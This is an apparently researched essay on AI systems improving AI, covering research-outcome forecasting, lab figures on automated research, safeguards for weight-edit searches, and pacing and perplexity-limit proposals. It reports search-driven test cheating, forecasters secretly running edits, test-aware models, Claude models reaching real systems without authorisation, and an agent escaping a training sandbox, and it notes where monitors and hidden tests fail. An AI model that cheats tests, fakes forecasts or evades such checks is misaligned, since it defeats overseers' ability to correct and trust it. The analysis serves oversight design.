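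This result seems to favor foresight over search, but only modestly. A note about what went wrong last time is likely to help, and a bad note does little harm because the model can ignore it, whereas a bad weight change can destroy a model, as the 9B Qwen model's edit did. The task series were also short, so improvements lasted for only 15 tasks in one and 89 in the other. An improvement that takes many resources might be worthwhile over thousands of tasks. Still, the figures show that a good forecaster would save the most resources by reducing testing.

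### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can forecast the results of AI research. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to break its safety rules, and asked models to predict which did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding related papers, and tested it on 1,585 other pairs. At least one method in each test pair appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

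The tuned system was right 77% of the time, while GPT-4.1 without the tuning was right about 52% of the time. The second figure slightly understates the untuned model's ability, because each model saw every pair twice, once in each order, and contradictory answers counted as an error. Guessing each answer at random would have scored 25%.

On 45 pairs about language models, the system got 29 right (64.4%) and a majority vote among five experts got 22 right (48.9%), a difference of seven pairs. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair. Using only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raises the experts' score to 60.0%. The system also scored 63.6% on ideas from unpublished projects, whose results it could not have read.

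Fine-tuning the model on outcomes alone raised its accuracy from 51.4% to 77.0%, while fine-tuning it to write out its reasoning first resulted in about 48%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning used for training was unsound because the untuned model had produced it. What the tuned system learned was closer to an experienced researcher's intuition than to a worked-out explanation. Even so, the system was not misled by superficial cues like an idea's age or the names of famous laboratories added to the losing ideas.

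### Learning from a record of experiments

Choosing between two published ideas is easier than deciding what to try next in one's own project. For *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues gathered 2,653 experiments from nine projects, which had used about 172,000 processor-hours. Each record describes a change to a training recipe or other set-up and the gain it produced. They then had Claude Opus 5 predict the gains from changes it had not seen, with or without records from the same project.

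The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains, where 1 means the forecaster put all the changes in the right order. The middle column gives the results for a simple statistical method that looks up the most similar past experiments.

| Project | Opus 5, no records | Most similar past experiments | Opus 5, with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
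| Training a diffusion language model | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Teaching maths with a stronger model's answers | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Speeding up a finished model | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

Opus 5 forecast fairly well without any records, and with them it outperformed the lookup method in every case. Records from other projects also helped, raising its average correlation across five pretraining projects from 0.63 to 0.73, compared with 0.36 for the lookup method.

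One case shows why looking up similar experiments fails. Switching to a variant of Muon, a method for computing weight updates, had improved training in most projects, so the lookup method predicted an improvement of 0.018 in the project's measure of loss. But this project already used Muon, and the variant worsened the result by 0.036. Opus 5 had predicted that it would worsen by 0.035, without seeing any records. That prediction is hard to explain as matching on surface features, and the model seems to have taken into account what the change would replace.

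Giving the model past records improved its forecasts more than having it reason more. On one project, raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the correlation from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.892. In an automated search limited to 24 experiments, using a forecaster with records from the same project also increased the best gain found by 15.8%.

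### Designing experiments better than experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models design experiments and learn from the results. The benchmark has eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or defending a model against hostile prompts. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a fixed programming agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. Each attempt can use one processor for 40 hours.

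Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same conditions, and used the best attempt on each task as the standard. A model that needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier averaged 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

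The multiplier of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, however long they took to reach, had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. So the models were getting much faster at reaching good solutions but only gradually better at improving on them.

The models' solutions were conventional. Of 540 that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, most adjusted a known recipe or combined known components, some altered a component, and none contained a component new to the literature, nor did any of the experts' solutions. Models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from noise. Those experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

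Much of the efficiency may also have depended on having a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

They tested forecasting separately by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the researchers' descriptions and the results so far. They divided each error by the typical change from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608, and even a perfect forecaster would be off by at least 0.211, because identical experiments give different results. Models closed about half of the gap between these two errors. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 keep thinking while experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions in advance, along with conditions for stopping an experiment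 early. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the margin of error is again wide enough that there may have been no improvement.

### Why this is not self-knowledge

These forecasts are the most successful on this subject, but all of them are about networks other than the one making the forecast. Opus 5 predicted the results of training models with as few as 100 million weights. It worked from descriptions of the training recipes and never saw the models' weights. It relied on the kind of knowledge human researchers get from reading papers and watching experiments succeed and fail, and its predictions improved when it was given more of that knowledge.

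A model that is good at forecasting experiments may not be good at predicting changes to itself. *Alignment Forecasting* found that models did slightly worse than guessing when they predicted the side effects of their own fine-tuning, though those were weaker models, and side effects are harder to predict than a benchmark score. But to predict the effects of its own retraining, a model would mostly have to treat itself like any other network with a known training recipe.

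An agent can also study the particular network it is improving. In doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), an agent reads a network's internal state during training, diagnoses what the network is failing to learn, and changes the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture. The agent uses more than general knowledge of machine learning, but it still learns about the network by measuring it, so an outside agent with the same readings could make the same diagnosis.

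### What the laboratories report

The companies that build the largest models have published figures on how much of their research AI now does, and the figures support different conclusions.

According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its programming tool Claude Code, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. As *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* summarises it, the essay also says that Claude matches or surpasses people at writing code and running experiments, but that research taste is still left to humans. Four months later, TasteVal found that Opus 5.5 was better than experts at designing experiments, which is one part of research taste, but it did not test choosing which problems are worth working on.

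The median OpenAI researcher spent almost nothing on coding agents in February 2026 and roughly $600 a day by late August, according to a chart of OpenAI's figures reproduced by Willison (2026). In September, the company announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern" on schedule. Its next goal is a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but that the laboratory's progress had not sped up significantly. Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, The News International covered an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement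 a major factor in its recent gains.

Read separately, the two statements give very different impressions, but both can be true. If AI does half of the work that people used to do, it is a major factor in the results, even if they arrive no faster. Kavukcuoglu may also have had more recent models in mind.

OpenAI's evidence of acceleration is more direct. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports the company's pretraining loss over time, measured on OpenAI's own code. The evaluation organisation METR calculated from this record that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. This doesn't contradict DeepMind's steady index, because the two companies measured different things about different models.

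### Experiments and success rates

None of these figures reveals how well anyone, human or AI, predicted the effects of a change. Suppose a laboratory runs n experiments a month and a share p of them lead to improvements. It then finds

n × p

improvements a month. More agents and more computing raise n. Better forecasts raise p. Karpathy's program ran about 350 experiments a day with a success rate of 2.9%, which gives ten improvements a day, and it could have reached twenty by doubling either number.

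The share of code that AI writes and the money researchers spend on agents mostly reflect n, the number of experiments tried. Falling loss reflects n multiplied by p, the chance that an experiment succeeds, along with the size of each improvement and the computing power used for the final training run. A laboratory could therefore speed up sevenfold because its agents try more things, even if they get no better at predicting which changes will work. TasteVal comes closer to measuring p because it holds the computing budget fixed, and its results show a steep trend. The laboratories could find out whether prediction is improving in their own research by counting how many experiments they run for each change they adopt, and by having their agents write down a forecast before every run.

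## What each route means for oversight

If a laboratory recorded its forecasts, it could see whether its predictions were improving, and outsiders could check them too. Overseers of AI development often have to judge a change that they did not make and cannot read from the weights. A person or model that understood the network well enough to choose the change can give them a reason and a forecast, but if the change was chosen because it scored best out of several hundred candidates, they have only test results. Most real changes fall in between, like Astra's edits to Qwen, which began with a sensible idea but took many test runs to get right.

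### Scoring a recorded forecast

Suppose a language model proposes an edit to a maths assistant that leaves many of its answers unfinished. Before anyone runs the edited network, the model submits a file with four parts:

1. The new weights.
2. A reason. The assistant gets stuck in loops, and the edit weakens a direction that goes with looping. The assistant should therefore finish more answers, and the share of finished answers that are correct should stay the same.
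3. A predicted gain. Accuracy will rise by 3 to 9 percentage points, with 80% confidence.
4. A probability for each of several side effects.

The reviewers store a digital fingerprint of the file, as Garrido Merchán did, and then run the tests.

To stop forecasters from simply giving wide ranges, a standard scoring rule penalises width as well as misses. For an 80% range from l to u, the penalty is

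(u − l) + 10m

where m is the distance by which the result falls outside the range, or zero if it falls inside. Suppose accuracy rises by 2 points. The model's penalty is 6 for the width of its range and 10 for missing by one point, or 16 in total. A forecaster who knew only that most earlier edits had gained between −2 and 8 points could have given that range and received a penalty of 10. So the edit helped, but the forecast was worse than a guess based on past edits.

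The reviewers score the side effects separately.

| Possible side effect | Model's forecast (%) | Rate among past edits (%) | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers become at least a tenth shorter | 90 | 50 | Yes |
| Programming score falls by more than 2 points | 10 | 20 | No |
| Refusals of harmful requests fall by more than 2 points | 5 | 20 | Yes |
| Agreement with users' mistakes rises by more than 2 points | 5 | 10 | No |

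The model's Brier score is 0.231, slightly better than the 0.235 that the past rates would give. Its forecasts were better for three of the four side effects, but its forecast for refusals was confident and wrong, which removed almost all of its advantage. That penalty seems fair, since the reviewers most needed to know about the fall in refusals.

Reviewers can cover effects missing from this list by hiding further tests from the model and also asking it for the probability that at least one of them will show a marked change.

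The model's explanation for an edit needs its own test, because a correct forecast can come with a false explanation. The small model in *Self-WSP*, for example, misdescribed one of its own successful edits. If an edit works by stopping loops, reversing its sign should cause more loops, and halving its strength should still help somewhat. The model should also predict these results in advance.

### How far a good record can be trusted

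It is hard to judge a forecaster from a single submission. Suppose a model assigns a 5% chance to each of 50 harmful side effects across many edits. If 5% is correct and the effects are independent, seven or more will occur only about 1% of the time, compared with about 90% of the time if the true chance is 20%. Fifty forecasts are usually enough, then, to detect a model that understates its risks by a factor of four.

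A record of good forecasts can justify trusting a model about ordinary side effects, but not about a rare harm that would be unacceptable even once. If 50 edits in a row cause no harm of some kind, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 edits without that harm.

A forecaster can also cheat by running the edited network first and presenting the result as a prediction, or by proposing only edits whose effects are easy to predict. Metering its computing power makes it harder to run the edited network secretly. Choosing easy edits matters less if an outside forecaster predicts the effects of the same edits, and comparing the two sets of predictions would also reveal any privileged access the first forecaster has to the network.

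A model that can foresee how training will alter it could also act on that foresight.

Reviewers would also like to know why ordinary training has the effects it does. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common. People who disagree about why a model became more deceptive could then compare measurements. Explaining an increase is easier than forecasting one, but forecasters can use the measured pressures as a starting point.

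### What a search rewards

A search favours any change that raises the score, including one that produces behaviour the score's designer did not want. Suppose that 1% of candidate changes make the network cheat on the test, which raises its score by about 20 points. The other changes have an average gain of zero, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The chance that at least one candidate makes the network cheat is 10% among ten candidates, 63% among 100, and almost 100% among 1,000. With 1,000 candidates, the search will almost always select a change that causes cheating, because the best of the others will gain only about 13 points.

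Retesting on new questions exposes a lucky winner, but it can miss this kind of gain, because the new score will be just as high if the trick works on those questions too.

Selection also strengthens traits that only tend to come with a high score. If a trait correlates at 0.3 with the score across candidates, choosing the best of 100 raises the trait by about 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 standard deviations on average. For example, a search that scored replies by users' ratings would probably make a model more flattering, even if nobody had thought about flattery.

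Language models that run a search can cheat too, for example by tampering with the test or finding the answers. The last version of the inner agent in AIDE² still cheated about a third of the time. The rate might be quite different in a search over weight changes, which may offer more or fewer chances to cheat.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, has found cheating in its past tests. NIST, its parent agency, describes one form called solution contamination, in which an agent solves a task using information it would not have in the setting the test imitates. The agent's score then overstates its ability, and a search that selects agents by that score would favour those that are good at finding such information.

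### Safeguards for a search

Hidden tests catch changes that only suit the practice questions. But each hidden score gives the search some information about the hidden questions, and after 100 candidates the hidden set has become another practice set. Developers should therefore use it only for finalists and replace it regularly. Hidden questions don't catch a trick that works on every question of the same kind. They may also miss bad behaviour in a model that can detect when it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

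Limiting the number of candidates weakens selection. In the example above, cutting the number from 1,000 to ten reduces the chance that at least one candidate cheats, from near certainty to 10%. It also lowers the best honest gain from about 13 points to 6, which gives developers a reason to resist the limit. The limit works only if someone can verify the count, because an agent with spare computing power could test more candidates privately and submit the best one. Even a limit of one candidate offers no protection if that candidate happens to be harmful.

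Checks for unrelated changes in behaviour can catch side effects, but running many of them forces reviewers to choose between more false alarms and more missed changes. If reviewers run 100 checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an edit that does nothing will set off about five alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm near 5%, they would have to lower the chance for each check to about 0.05%. Suppose one check consists of 500 harmful requests, of which the model normally refuses 95%. At the 5% level, a fall of about 2.3 percentage points in the refusal rate raises an alarm. At the stricter level, the fall must reach 4.5 points, so a real fall of 4 points would often go unnoticed. Reviewers can avoid most of this problem by starting at the 5% level, then using new questions to repeat the checks that raised an alarm.

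They should also compare each new version with the last one that people reviewed in full, not only with the one before it. If each change lowers refusals by half a point and the permitted fall is 2 points per change, 20 changes can lower refusals by 10 points without raising an alarm. Comparison with the reviewed version would raise an alarm at the fifth change, when the total fall reaches 2.5 points. These checks still miss behaviours outside the list. An adapter trained to describe weight differences might reveal some of those behaviours, but not the inputs that trigger them.

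Logs let people find out later what the tests missed, if they look in the right place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered only while gathering material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had been in the logs for about seven months.

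Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further cases as serious as the first four. Searching logs at this scale is therefore feasible, but a reviewing model can make mistakes. NIST reports that people checked every instance of cheating that CAISI's tool found, but that the tool may still have missed some. Logs from a weight search should also record every discarded candidate, because evaluating the selected one requires knowing how many others were rejected.

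Rollback limits the damage from a harmful change discovered late. For weights, it is simple in principle, because a developer can keep the old file and reload it. But restoring the file does not undo anything the changed model did in the meantime, such as leaking data or writing code that other systems now use. Rollback also becomes harder when later changes build on earlier ones. In the *WeightCode* experiments, Claude wrote an image-contrast edit to work around an earlier noise edit. Removing the noise edit alone would leave a network that nobody had tested. The safe choice is to return to the last version before the harmful change and lose all later changes.

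Human reviewers can catch a badly chosen goal, such as a missing test or a score that measures the wrong thing, but they can't review every candidate change. Karpathy's autoresearch program ran about 350 experiments a day, and reviewing each for half an hour would take 175 hours. Reviewing only the ten or so changes it adopted each day would take about five hours. But if reviewers see only a high score and a page of numbers that nobody can interpret, they have little reason to reject any of those changes.

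People also approve harmful training without realising it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists mistakes that Anthropic disclosed in August, including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Adding more people may not help if AI models take over the work. In September, ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development. Anthropic defines leading as completing most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

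### Comparing the two routes

| | Change chosen by understanding | Change found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Few test runs, but the network needs study first | Many test runs, fast when each one is short |
| Warning before the change runs | A forecast of harm or an implausible reason | None about the particular change |
| Warning afterwards | A gap between forecast and result | A failed test |
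| What an outside auditor can verify | The record of forecasts and further tests of the reason | The number of candidates, the logs and the test results |

A gap between forecast and result can reveal a problem even when the result looks good. If a model predicts that an edit will gain 3 to 9 points and it gains 30, the reviewers know that the prediction failed to account for something, and they should hold the edit back until they find out what. A search without forecasts would select the same edit for its high score, because nothing would show that the gain was unexpected.

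A search must also run every candidate to learn anything about it, so a dangerous candidate can do harm before anyone has a reason to worry. This is a practical concern. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it.

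Understanding could be less safe in one respect, because a developer who needs fewer test runs per improvement could improve a model much faster, leaving overseers less time between changes. Better forecasts help overseers only if developers share them and spend some of the saved time on checking.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

Reviews of finished models already combine evidence about training with evidence from tests. In its August report, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. One supporting claim is that the training processes were unlikely to produce such misalignment, which depends on understanding what training does. Another is based on tests of the models. If developers found most improvements by search, the first claim would be much weaker and the argument would have to rely mainly on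 the tests.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low. They thought so mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

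The second criticism is more serious for prediction. If a method would give much the same answer whether the risk was low or high, one correct answer is little evidence that the method will be right about the next model. An argument based on limited capability also stops holding as models improve.

METR has found similar gaps in Anthropic's evidence on a different risk, that AI might automate research. Reviewing Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence, including its own tests, led it to agree. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again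 judged the risk of catastrophe low, this time for models from July, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Outside review of this kind can work under both routes, but it is slow. The October review appeared about three months after the models it assessed. A system that adopted one weight change a day would have made about 90 changes in that time, so reviewers would have to judge the process that selects the changes as well as the model. The October review was based on the risk report alone, but an auditor of a search would need the logs. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review's publication, though it removed nothing.

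### Amodei's assessments and waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for companies that build the most advanced models. It would require them to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk.

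An assessment at the start of training is a forecast, so it suits changes that somebody understands. If a search will choose the change, the assessor can describe the score, the tests and the limits on the search, but not the change it will find. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, similarly calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation, as a goal to work towards. Either document could include numerical predictions about the model's behaviour. Adding the results afterwards would help readers judge how far to trust the next document.

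Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The waiting period works under both routes because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. It may help most with a search, where safety depends on tests and good tests take time. Deciding when it applies is difficult, because a long series of small weight edits could make a model much more capable without any one of them producing a clearly new model. The rule would have to be based on the total improvement since the last waiting period.

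Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, even on the generous assumption that it started in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would cause a delay of about two weeks under the same model if it continued. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. All these estimates of delay are very uncertain.

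Lifland would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap lowers the number of experiments (n in the previous section) but not the share that succeed (p). If a cap halves n while better forecasts double p, the number of improvements stays the same. A cap therefore restrains search more reliably than understanding, and regulators would need to lower it as forecasts improved.

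### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's objections

OpenAI's proposal would limit what models can do, regardless of how developers achieve those capabilities. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI call on laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They argue that even if it is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

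The suggested measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of about 2, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that OpenAI does not say where this limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

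A limit on perplexity would work for improvements to pretraining under both routes, because it applies whether insight or trial and error lowered the loss. But the proposed measure applies to the base model, before reinforcement learning, so it excludes later training and weight edits and would not have counted even Astra's large improvement to Qwen's maths score.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a similar objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss useful in research for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which are described in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The first is that loss doesn't capture progress from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's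 general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, compared with o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily evade the limit by changing their training in ways that worsen the measured loss without weakening the model. This could also happen unintentionally, because a company that looks for the most capable model the limit allows will tend to select models whose loss understates their abilities.

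The last objection is that the limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents. The limit would move effort from a better-understood stage of training to one where scores drive selection more directly.

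Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, capabilities rose about half as fast as at the open frontier (range 35% to 75%). If this also holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Halving it would still be a large effect compared with Lifland's estimates for the waiting period.

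Kaplan also proposes tracking capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would cover both routes better, though a company would have to repeat them after every important edit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who suggested perplexity as the measure, proposes that companies stay below each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a certain milestone. Such a milestone could include a company's scored record of forecasts.

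### The case against such rules

Amodei opposes a general pause partly because AI could bring great benefits, such as new medical treatments, and partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Both arguments also apply to slower rules. A company that waits alone loses ground, and OpenAI says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". Lifland, by contrast, argues that because the United States is not years ahead of China, making the risk very small would require an international agreement and an early pause.

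Some critics doubt the companies' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. In June, when Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated slowdown, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that it did not seem a genuine call to slow down. A self-serving proposal can still be right, but the concern about capture has some merit here because hidden tests, complete logs and resident evaluators cost a small team about as much as a large company. Much of the research on weight edits used models small enough for a university to run, and rules that covered such work would mostly protect the largest developers. Amodei's proposal partly avoids this problem by applying only to frontier companies.

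A stricter rule that allowed only explained changes would also block useful ones. Evolution strategies beat standard training methods on Countdown, though nobody could have predicted what each update would do to the model. The rule might also encourage fluent explanations, whether or not they were correct.

Regulators with the power to block models may also be unable to judge risk well enough to use it fairly. Lifland expects disputed judgements to be unavoidable given the state of risk assessment, but supports the power anyway because the alternative is to trust the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions whether careful work can make the risks very small, a more basic assumption that Amodei asserts without much argument.

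Recorded forecasts also create a legal problem. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new rules. If a company's own model had forecast a 20% chance of a harmful side effect and that harm occurred, the forecast would be strong evidence against the company. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid written forecasts or keep the probabilities low. If the rules required a forecast for every adopted change and an outside auditor scored them all, developers could not avoid making forecasts, and a habit of understating risks would eventually show in the scores.
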